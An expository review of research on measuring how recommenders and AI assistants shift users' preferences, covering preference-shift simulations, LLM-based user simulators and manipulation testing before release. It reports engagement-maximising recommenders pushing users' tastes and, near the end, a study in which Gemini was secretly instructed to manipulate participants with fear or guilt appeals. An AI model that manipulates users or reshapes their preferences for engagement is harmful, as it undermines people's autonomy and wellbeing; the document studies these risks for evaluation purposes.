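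Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable. When they deliberately gave the network wrong values of $\beta$, its estimates of tastes stayed close to the best possible. They also found that a worse choice rule led to worse predictions of choices. A developer can check those predictions against the log, which would give some sign of a bad rule.

### Users who adapt to their feed

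In the simulation, tastes and items are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's tastes, so an item that matches those tastes exactly has a value of 1, and one in the opposite direction has a value of −1. All users start with tastes near 130°.

Users' tastes change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. After seeing a slate, users expect later slates to contain even more of whatever was common in it. For example, after a slate with 60% cooking and 40% sport, they expect 77% cooking. They then tend to adopt tastes that will make the expected slates more enjoyable, although enjoyment judged by their current tastes gets 90% of the weight.

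Users also choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, and most consistently near 270°. Consistent users more often pick what suits them, which counts as higher engagement. A recommender that plans ahead therefore gets more engagement by moving users' tastes to 270°. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation to create this incentive.

### Natural shifts and the penalty

The method also compares the predicted shift with benchmarks to judge whether it is acceptable. One benchmark is the user's initial tastes. Another is the natural preference shift, which is how the user's tastes would have changed under a recommender that picks at random. Carroll and colleagues would ideally have used the tastes of somebody who could see and consider all available content. No such person exists, so they used a random recommender, which at least isn't optimised for any goal.

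They score each item a user picks by the user's current tastes, initial tastes and natural tastes (those the user would have under a random recommender), then add the three scores. Suppose a recommender has moved a user's tastes from 130° to 270°, while a random one would have moved them to 80°. An item picked at 270° then scores 1 by current tastes, −0.77 by initial tastes and −0.98 by natural tastes, for a total of −0.75. If the user's tastes had stayed at 130° and the user had picked an item there, the total would be 2.64.

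To train a recommender that avoids such shifts, they subtract a penalty from engagement:

$$r_{\text{now}} \;-\; \nu_1\,(r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{initial}}) \;-\; \nu_2\,(r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{natural}})$$

If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are both one third, this is the average of the three values. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally. The penalty is deliberately cautious, so it would also count against a recommender that helped somebody discover a love of opera if random slates would not have done so.

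### Estimated and true scores

The log contained 10,000 sessions of ten slates each, and the network trained on 7,500 of those sessions. In half the sessions, the old policy picked from slates that each concentrated on one part of the circle. In the other half, it showed an even mix of everything 80% of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise. The new recommenders could use six types of concentrated slate.

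On held-out sessions from the same old policies, the network estimated tastes almost as well as someone who knew the users' true rule. It also predicted how tastes would drift under the random recommender, but this was an easy test because the network had trained on about 400 sessions identical to the ones it was predicting. The random recommender always shows the even mix, and the old policy did the same for all ten slates in about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the sessions in its second half.

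The long-horizon recommenders, which maximise value over a whole session rather than just for the next choice, were harder to predict. The table compares two that Carroll and colleagues trained directly on the "real" simulated users. Each figure is the total value of a user's picks in a session.

| Value judged by | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
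|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| Initial tastes | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural tastes | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

The unpenalised recommender pushed users towards one spot on the circle, and the content they ended up with had negative value when judged by either their initial or their natural tastes. The network estimated both values as positive, so it understated the harm of the recommender that changed tastes most. Its errors for the penalised recommender were smaller and in the opposite direction.

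In practice, a developer would train a new recommender against the network, since letting an untested one experiment on people is risky. Carroll and colleagues tried this too. The unpenalised recommender trained this way had a true score of 3.36, but the network's estimate was 7.17. The penalised one had a true score of 15.52 and an estimate of 15.15.

### The audit against six assumptions

Real people could break any of the six assumptions behind a frozen prediction, but the simulated users satisfy five of them by construction.

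| Assumption | In the simulation | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity | Holds, because expectations come only from slates in the history | Fails if a news story or announcement changes what users expect |
| Overlap | Holds for single slates but barely for long runs of similar ones | The same problem, with far more kinds of content |
| Complete record | Holds, because nothing outside the session matters | Fails if the log omits information that the recommender used and that also affects choices |
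| Stable dynamics | Holds, because tastes follow one rule under every recommender | Uncertain, since people may respond differently to a system they distrust |
| No spillovers | Holds, because each user is alone | Fails if friends discuss what they watch |
| Stable measurement | Holds, because one choice rule applies throughout | Fails if a new feature such as autoplay changes what a "choice" means |

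The simulated users form expectations about their feed, but exogeneity still holds because they base those expectations only on slates that the network also receives. An announcement that the feed would soon be all sport would change real users' expectations without appearing in those slates.

The errors in the experiment most likely come from a lack of overlap between the old and new policies. A recommender that pushes everyone towards 270° presumably shows similar slates repeatedly. The concentrated slates in the log had 36 possible centres, seven of which lie within 30° of any given centre. If the old policy drew each slate independently, the chance that all ten slates in a session were centred within 30° of a given centre was less than one in ten million. The network's training data therefore included every type of slate the new recommender used, but almost certainly no user who was shown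 only those slates.

Carroll and colleagues hoped that logs from "many, diverse policies" would help. Such logs would fill this gap only if some of those policies had shown people long runs of the same content.

### Ranking without calibration

The estimates did not match the true values, but they correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones. Carroll and colleagues present this as initial evidence that the method could help developers choose between recommenders. A developer using these estimates to choose one of the four for release would have avoided the harmful ones.

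The network ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly relative to each other because their true scores differed by at least 9 points, while its largest error was 3.8. It put the two penalised recommenders, which were only half a point apart, in the wrong order. It could also misorder recommenders with a wider gap, because it overestimated the scores of those that changed users' tastes most. For example, a gentler recommender with a true score of 8, estimated correctly, would have ranked below an unpenalised one that the network scored at 8.91 but whose true score was 6.33.

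A ranking is even less useful for deciding whether to release any recommender. Suppose the company requires a score of at least 8. The unpenalised recommender's estimated score meets this requirement but its true score does not, and comparing it with other candidates would not reveal the error.

Developers also need to know how large the effects are to weigh drawbacks against benefits. In the table, the penalty actually reduces engagement by 30% (from 7.49 to 5.28), but the estimated reduction is 3% (from 5.58 to 5.42). A company might adopt the penalty because it expects to lose almost no engagement, then abandon it when engagement falls. The estimates also understate the benefit, with a gain in the summed score of about 6 points instead of almost 10.

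### Rival accounts of how tastes change

No published study appears to have tested this method on real users. Outside researchers seldom have the necessary access because most popular recommenders are proprietary, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out. Later studies give some idea of what such a test would have to deal with.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues turn three effects from psychology into models of how tastes change. They imagine a user, Alice, who dislikes sport but keeps seeing it in her feed.

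- *Mere exposure*: people come to like what they see often, so Alice warms to sport.
- *Operant conditioning*: people turn towards content that is better than they expected and away from content that is worse, so it depends on the clips.
- *Hedonic adaptation*: people return to a baseline, so Alice goes back to disliking sport.

In the model of mere exposure, each viewing closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the user's tastes and the content. If Alice's taste for sport starts at −0.5, the content is at 1, and the fraction is 10%, her taste reaches about +0.48 after ten clips. In the model of hedonic adaptation, her taste eventually returns to −0.5.

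Curmei and colleagues cite experiments with opposite results. In one, each extra viewing of a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 over three 15-second viewings. Curmei and colleagues say their models need testing on real data before anyone uses them for real systems. A network can be trained without assuming either effect in advance, but it can distinguish them only if the log contains enough repetition.

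Even a short session can change how people rate content. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed online workers comics from five series. Two groups saw each series equally often but in a different order. After less than half an hour, the groups' average ratings of one series differed by 0.57 points on a nine-point scale (95% interval 0.30 to 0.84). Ratings are therefore not fixed, though people may have judged each comic against the one before it without any change in taste.

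Most simulations since 2022 still rely on hand-written rules. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes such models from learned ones and cites Carroll and colleagues' work as an example of the latter. Its other example, *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023), learns from real data but deals mainly with shifts with outside causes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds users who reject content to limit how far their opinions drift, but it too is theoretical.

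*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates users' tastes from a real dataset, then simulates people who pick from the recommended list with a certain probability and otherwise choose for themselves. Real people may follow a good recommender more often than a bad one, so that probability could change with the policy.

### Changed choices without changed tastes

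People's behaviour can change for a long time while their tastes stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from the behaviour the campaign caused and changed people's feeds. Anyone who inferred tastes from viewing totals would have wrongly concluded that tastes had shifted. Carroll and colleagues' choice rule avoids this particular mistake because it accounts for how much of each kind of content was on the slate.

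The network does not account for what people learn from a recommendation. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found in another field experiment that recommendations raise consumption by more than exposure alone can explain. If someone chooses a film because a recommendation persuaded them it was good, the network will treat that choice as evidence of a taste for that kind of film.

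A similar question arises with chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human.

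People who had talked to the AI also rated it as more supportive than they had expected, whatever they had originally chosen. They may simply have learned what it can do. Whether their beliefs or their tastes changed hardly matters for predicting their next choice, but it is very important for judging the shift, because few people would object to a system that corrects users' mistaken beliefs about it.

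Other evidence suggests that some preferences are stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words may have encouraged some to agree. But broad wishes about how an AI should behave could well be steadier than a choice between two conversation partners.

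### The choice of baseline

Most of the 25-percentage-point gap between the two groups came from people who became less keen on AI after talking to a stranger, not from people whom the AI won over. The group sizes that Shi and colleagues report imply that about 68% of the people assigned to the AI had chosen AI beforehand, so the share choosing it rose by only 2 points. Among those assigned to a human, it fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The AI's influence therefore looks large compared with that of a human conversation, but small compared with people's earlier choices.

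Shi and colleagues studied preferences over a longer period, using the four-week trial of 981 people whose wellbeing Fang and colleagues had already reported. Daily conversations with AI made people more inclined to discuss personal matters with AI and less inclined to discuss them with humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

Natural shifts are one possible baseline for comparison, but Carroll later criticised their use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Derek, who longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. If an AI assistant pushed him into that life, he would hate it. Left alone, he would still want to be a poet, so a system that judges outcomes by his natural preferences will push him into it. Using natural preferences also means giving up on helping people develop further than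 they would have by themselves.

That paper compares eight possible goals for a system that can change what people want. It finds that each either permits influence that people may not want or makes the system so cautious that it can hardly do anything. The comparison assumes that the designer already knows how preferences change, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that in practice the designer would have to learn this from data.

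Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose setting limits instead. For example, a policy would be acceptable only if it kept the conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values below a fixed level. They acknowledge that nobody can observe these preferences directly, so a system would have to infer them from behaviour and language. To check a new policy against such a limit before release, a developer would need calibrated estimates, because a ranking of candidate policies doesn't show which ones meet the limit.

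## Language models as simulated users

Carroll and colleagues' network infers hidden preferences from what people choose from a list. Developers simulate chatbot users with language models instead, and use these simulated users to train assistants, score customer-service agents and sometimes test a model for manipulation. Such a simulator can predict responses to a new policy only if its behaviour changes with the policy roughly as people's would.

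### Two kinds of simulator

A role-playing simulator is an ordinary language model with instructions to act as a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Joseph Suh and colleagues, describes the most common version. The prompt gives the model a goal, such as shortening a text, and tells it to play a human who gives little detail. The developer needs no records of real users. Some versions start each conversation with a real person's first message, or add a personality trait such as impatience.

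A fine-tuned simulator is a language model trained further on the user's side of real conversations. Naous and colleagues built one from people's chats with ChatGPT. Suh and colleagues built another from the public WildChat conversations and gave it a short summary of what each user wanted.

Most role-playing simulators are models that companies trained to be helpful assistants, so they write cooperative, orderly messages even when playing users. Real users phrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience. A simulator fine-tuned on the log can learn these habits.

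### A simulator that can read about the change

A developer can describe a rule change in a language model's prompt, whereas a click model fitted to an old log has no input for that information. In the plan example, the developer could tell a simulated user that the assistant now approves nine plans in ten, including most of the bad ones. The simulated user might then stop acting on approvals, without the developer having to know anyone's threshold or specify how people weigh evidence.

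Language models are also trained on far more varied data than a company's log, which may cover only one policy. Their training text describes how people reacted to many changes, including new taxes, redesigned websites and learning that a friend was a flatterer. It includes people who misread an announcement or never saw it, so the developer doesn't have to assume that users are rational.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites the Lucas critique as a reason to use AI models as stand-ins for people. Traditional simulations give each person hand-written rules, which may fail when public policy changes. Economists have often responded by assuming that people optimise perfectly, which they don't. Language models share many human biases and can still adapt to a policy change.

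But every simulator holds something fixed. If $w$ stands for the network's weights, $d$ for its instructions and $h$ for the conversation so far, the simulator gives the next message $y$ a probability of

$$P_w(y \mid d, h)$$

With a role-playing simulator, the developer changes $d$ to describe the new policy and keeps $w$ fixed. The prediction is right if the weights already accurately represent how people respond to such a policy, even though nobody has used the new assistant yet.

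A fine-tuned simulator holds more fixed, because its training fits $w$ to the old users' responses. It therefore reacts to the new assistant's replies as users of the old assistant would have. This is the frozen prediction again, but of text instead of clicks. The developer could add a description of the new policy to the prompt, but the training conversations all took place under old policies, so they contain no examples of how that description should change a response.

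The developer also decides which simulated users know about the change. Even a simulator that perfectly imitates users with the 60% threshold could therefore predict that anywhere from 0% to 90% will act, depending on how many of them the developer informs in the prompts. The simulator can't predict what share of real users will notice the change.

### Real and simulated customers

Researchers have compared simulators with people, though mostly under a single policy. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a language model plays an airline passenger or a shopper with a problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent for both.

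They scored each simulator's similarity to people from 0 to 100, as the average of six parts. Four parts compare how often people and simulators do certain things. If the two rates are $M$ and $H$, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives about 7 points out of 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, which gives about 48 points. The remaining two parts compare customers' ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate on easier and harder tasks.

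The table shows scores for the best simulator and for UserLM-8B, Naous and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator. The first column compares separate groups of people with one another.

| Part of the score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Sharing of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Asking and expressing doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
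| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

The simulators made the agent look better than it was because they were more cooperative than people. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator often gives the full name, email address and order number at once. Simulators also complained less when the agent made a mistake.

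An agent that is good at drawing out missing details gains less from simulated customers who volunteer everything, so a simulated test could rank it below a worse agent. A developer can't correct for this by subtracting the same 14 points from every agent's score.

The success rates come from an automatic check of the final database, which is a poor guide to what customers thought. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

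Zhou and colleagues measured realism under one policy, so a high score would not show that a simulator can predict how customers respond to a different agent. They repeated the evaluation with Gemini-3.1-Pro as the agent, and the ranking of the simulators stayed largely the same. But the scores compare averages over many conversations. A simulator that expressed anger as often as people do, but at the wrong moments, could still score well, and it would not help predict what happens when an agent starts making different mistakes. The human participants were also playing a role, and might have behaved differently with their own money and flights at stake.

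### Older models and newer ones

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are now outdated, so the score of 76.0 reflects what older models could do. We can't assume that newer ones come much closer to people. Zhou and colleagues found that generally more capable models were not reliably better simulators outside the GPT series, and within it the score rose only from 71.2 for GPT-4o to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. When they rewrote the prompt for GPT-5-mini to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

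Training models directly to imitate people has helped more. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, DITTO, using a language model's written criticism of its attempts. On two tests of user simulation, DITTO scored 0.93 and 0.71, compared with 0.58 and 0.54 for GPT-5.4, a leading general-purpose model. These scores measure how well a model plays a user, and a simulator could score well without being able to predict how people would respond to an assistant they haven't used.

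### Training against a simulator, testing on people

Suh and colleagues came closer to testing a new policy. They trained copies of a small assistant (3 billion parameters) in conversation with simulated users, changing only which simulated user each copy was trained with. Language-model judges scored each conversation, and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because training changed each assistant's policy, its simulated user had to stand in for people's responses to a policy that no person had encountered.

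Afterwards, 283 people used the assistants to write blog posts, stories or personal statements. On each of at least five turns, they compared replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The assistant trained with a role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting assistant (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting assistant (54.3% to 61.8%) and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing user.

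Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulators it had not practised with. The first three columns of numbers give the judges' average score out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a column, because some simulated users are easier to please.

| Assistant practised with | Tested with role-playing user | Tested with fine-tuned user | Tested with second fine-tuned user | People preferring it to the starting assistant |
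|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Role-playing user with personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

A developer who relied on the role-playing user would have expected a 20-point improvement that people did not notice. They would also have seen almost no difference between the assistants in the second and last rows, although people preferred the one in the last row. The fine-tuned user correctly favoured that assistant, by nearly 10 points, but it also showed a 12-point improvement for the role-play-trained assistant over the starting one, which people did not confirm. The judges or the range of tasks may be at fault instead of the simulated user, since people did only writing tasks and the simulated conversations covered all kinds of requests.

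As the fine-tuned simulator grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate over the starting version rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on a separate set of real requests. Using newer and larger models for the role-playing user brought no significant gain, perhaps because a stronger model writes more fluently without sounding more like a user.

### What the second log adds

The first fine-tuned simulator was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Suh and colleagues fitted a second one to conversations with other assistants at other times, and used it only for testing. The assistant trained with the first simulator led the next best assistant by 2.2 points when tested with that simulator and by 6.0 points when tested with the second. This suggests that what it learned was not specific to users of those two models in that period.

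This is good evidence that an old log can help improve an assistant that didn't produce it, but weaker evidence that people's responses stayed the same. The second simulator is also a model, and the result could occur if the two groups of users were only broadly alike, for example if both tended to give vague instructions. Testing whether responses stayed the same would require comparing what the two simulators write after identical conversations.

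A win rate is also a weak test of a simulator's accuracy, because a simulator that gets much wrong can still improve an assistant as long as its errors don't change which replies work better. Suh and colleagues note that a simulator has to stay realistic as training changes the assistant's policy.

Fine-tuned simulators were the best in this study but among the worst on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned simulators they tested did badly because they didn't follow the complicated instructions for playing each customer. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. τ-bench was also further from the training data. Suh and colleagues tested on open-ended chat, which is what WildChat contains, whereas an airline's customers have account numbers and deal with refund rules and an agent that can refuse requests. Fitting a simulator to real users seems to help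 less when the new conversations differ from the old ones, as we would expect from the lack of overlap.

### Predicting experiments

Neither comparison tested whether language models can respond to a written description of something new, which is the main argument for using them. The simulated users were given a goal but no description of how the assistant worked. For evidence, we have to turn to studies in which language models predict the results of experiments.

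*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a survey experiment, researchers show different groups different texts, such as two versions of a political message, and compare their answers. GPT-4 answered as members of the public who had read each version, and the difference between its average answers for the two versions was the predicted effect.

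GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone cannot explain it.

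The language models succeeded at predicting responses to untried messages, but they systematically overestimated effect sizes. A developer could use the predictions to guess which of two warnings will deter more people from a bad plan, but the predicted difference would be too large. In 15 larger studies, which compared many treatments at once, the correlation was lower, though still similar to that of pooled expert forecasts.

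Field experiments measure what people do in everyday settings instead of what they say in a survey. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. The method did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Questions about whether an assistant flatters people or makes them dependent may be closer to these difficult cases.

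### Games that nobody had played

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) tested language models on rule changes. They started with a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 units of money, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus. The best request depends on what the other player asks for, and people differ in how many steps ahead they reason.

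Manning and Horton gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of reasoning, and chose the mixture that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the original game. Before using the mixture for predictions, they checked it on variants of the game, because instructions that fit one game may not suit another. In their example, people share $20, and a simulated player told to offer a random amount between $6 and $9 might match the data perfectly, but that instruction makes no sense when there is only $5 to share. An instruction to be "self-interested but fair" can match the same data and still make sense in the smaller game. A test on held-back data from the $20 game wouldn't reveal this difference, because both instructions would pass.

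To test how well the mixture carried over to new games, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 of them by varying features such as the range of choices and the bonus. Some of the games rewarded cooperation, while others were pure contests. The researchers picked 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the simulated players assigned people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the special instructions, 1.38 times as much as game theory's equilibrium predictions did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning did.

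The simulated players were finished months before the games existed, so this is a demanding test of responses to new rules. The method resembles structural estimation, but with a sentence about how someone reasons instead of a parameter. However, it worked under favourable conditions, since everyone read the complete rules and played once. Users of a new assistant seldom know its policy, and many of the important changes in their behaviour come from weeks of experience. Manning and Horton also point out that no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new settings without a correct causal model. Their guarantee covers only the set of games they sampled from.

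### Centaur and the missing instructions

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's next choice better than existing cognitive models in all but one of the experiments, a result also reported in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), which criticises the model. Centaur also generalised to new participants and some new tasks.

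Critics doubt that Centaur uses task descriptions the way a person would. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the cognitive models. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding deleted the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an order to press J every time, and Centaur still did better than the cognitive models on all four. When they left only the sequence of keys a person had pressed, it did better than them on two.

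The order to press J does not settle whether Centaur uses its instructions. The record still showed a participant pressing other keys, so a sensible forecaster would also have concluded that this person was ignoring the order. Centaur was significantly less accurate without the proper instructions, so it made some use of them. But much of its accuracy evidently came from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

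Patterns in a person's earlier choices help greatly in predicting their next choice, but they help little in predicting the response to a new policy, because the person has not yet made any choices under it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that when Centaur had to generate a whole sequence of choices by itself, its behaviour diverged systematically from people's on the tasks examined. A developer who simulates users of an unreleased assistant needs to generate whole sequences like these.

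### Too many typical people

Language models also tend to give the typical human answer too often. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared eight of them with human data. In one test, the models played 1,000 American households and chose between seven ways of adjusting their spending after an unexpected change in earnings. All but two of the models matched the spread of human answers less well than giving each option the same probability would have.

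In another test, applicants for a call-centre job chose between office work and an arrangement such as working from home, at various wages. As the pay gap changed, people switched gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched almost all at once.

In the plan example, informed users had thresholds spread evenly between 12.5% and 75%, and the correct prediction was that 62% would act. A simulator that gives everyone the middle threshold of about 44% predicts 90%, which is 28 points too high even though it describes the typical user correctly.

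Saxena and colleagues recommend decision models, a new kind of AI model that outputs a probability for each option instead of text. The four best decision models matched the spread of human answers more closely than the language models did in the survey, the job choices and a set of economic games, although language models matched the typical answer in the games better. Neither kind reproduced how often people choose carelessly. Between 25% and 30% of the real job applicants seem to have chosen at random, compared with under 10% for almost every model.

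These results do not test the claim about the Lucas critique, because the models predicted choices in situations that researchers had already studied. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the human data were probably in the training text. They also warn that the most capable models are often more rational than people on economic tasks. A simulated user that calculates the 56% correctly may therefore be a worse guide to real users than one that makes the usual human mistake.

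### Transformers under a changed rule

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) did test a change of policy, using artificial economies in which households and firms look ahead. Xu trained several kinds of neural network to predict an economy's next state from its current state and the latest shocks. These included transformers, the design behind most language models. The networks learned from data under one public policy, and Xu then tested them under another. The table gives the transformer's error relative to the normal variation in the data.

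| Change of rule | Trained under the old rule only | Trained under many rules |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending becomes higher and more persistent | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Government controls its debt and spending more tightly | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Central banks also respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The error was large only where the new rule moved the economy into conditions the training data did not cover. Under the other three changes, the economy stayed within the range of the training data and models trained on the old data predicted fairly well, which fits Rudebusch's finding that simple models still worked after modest rule changes. Outside that range, flexible networks had the largest errors. Under the new spending rule, a simple linear model trained on the old data had an error of 0.69, less than a quarter of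 the transformer's.

The right-hand column gives developers only limited support for collecting logs under many policies. Xu's broader training data included rules similar to those in the test, and the data came from solving the same equations that generated the right answers. Xu states that the improvement does not show that the networks can extrapolate to a rule outside their training data.

Developers have no such equations for their users. *Economic World Model* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty for whole economies by using trained agents to make decisions and economic theory to calculate their effects on the economy. If the agents' behaviour stays fixed when the public policy changes, Lucas's objection still applies to them. A developer could instead have a role-playing model generate conversations under untried policies and train a user model on the results. The log would then cover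 more situations, but every response in it would be based on the role-playing model's existing representation of how people behave.

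## Influence estimates in decisions to release AI systems

Before releasing a new model, companies now pay strangers to talk to it, test it in conversations with simulated users, and give it to a small share of their customers for a trial. The tests with people provide direct evidence about the new policy, which logs from old policies cannot. But the release decision depends on how the model will affect its regular users over months, and none of these tests measures that.

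### What the rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its section on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers the most advanced models. Developers who sign this chapter agree to assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must monitor it afterwards, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

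The code lets the developer choose the test, and its examples include benchmarks, simulations and studies with people. It requires external validity, which it defines as results that can serve as a proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. The definition does not mention whether people in the test behave like the model's users.

Some companies also have their own rules. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The current version, from April 2026, lists manipulation under misuse, together with weapons and cyberattacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) includes a similar assessment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card (a safety report published with a model) for an August update to ChatGPT. It rates the models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but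 not persuasion, though it does test whether the models encourage emotional reliance.

A framework for misuse covers how somebody could deliberately use a model to manipulate people. A model can also influence people in ways nobody intended, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, and a test designed for misuse may miss that.

### What each test must assume

Each kind of test avoids some of the six assumptions behind a frozen prediction and still needs others.

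| Assumption | Paid participants | Simulated users | Short live comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity | Avoided for the old policy, but people must respond as they would outside a study | Needed, because the simulator's habits come from earlier systems | Avoided |
| Overlap | Avoided for the topics in the test | Needed, because the simulator must know how people react to such replies | Avoided, except for situations too rare to occur in the trial |
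| Complete record | Avoided by assigning people at random | Needed if the simulator learned from logs | Avoided by assigning users at random |
| Stable dynamics | Needed to get from one session to months | Needed for the same reason | Needed to get from days or weeks to months |
| No spillovers | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Stable measurement | Needed if opinions stand in for actions | Needed if bad replies stand in for harm | Needed if approval stands in for benefit |

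### Paying people to talk to the model

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, investing and health supplements. Participants first rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read one-sided information cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side and, for half of these people, to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. Finally, participants rated their belief again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

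Gemini had its strongest effects in investing, where it changed people's beliefs and persuaded them to stake money more often than the cards did. Its effects were weaker on public policy and weakest on health, where it strengthened people's beliefs about supplements less often than the cards did when not instructed to manipulate. Results from India differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only in Britain learns little about users in India.

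Another language model checked Gemini's replies on public policy for manipulative techniques. It found them in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. But people were about equally likely to change their minds or act whether or not Gemini had those instructions. Someone who only counted techniques would have expected a difference in influence that the experiment did not detect.

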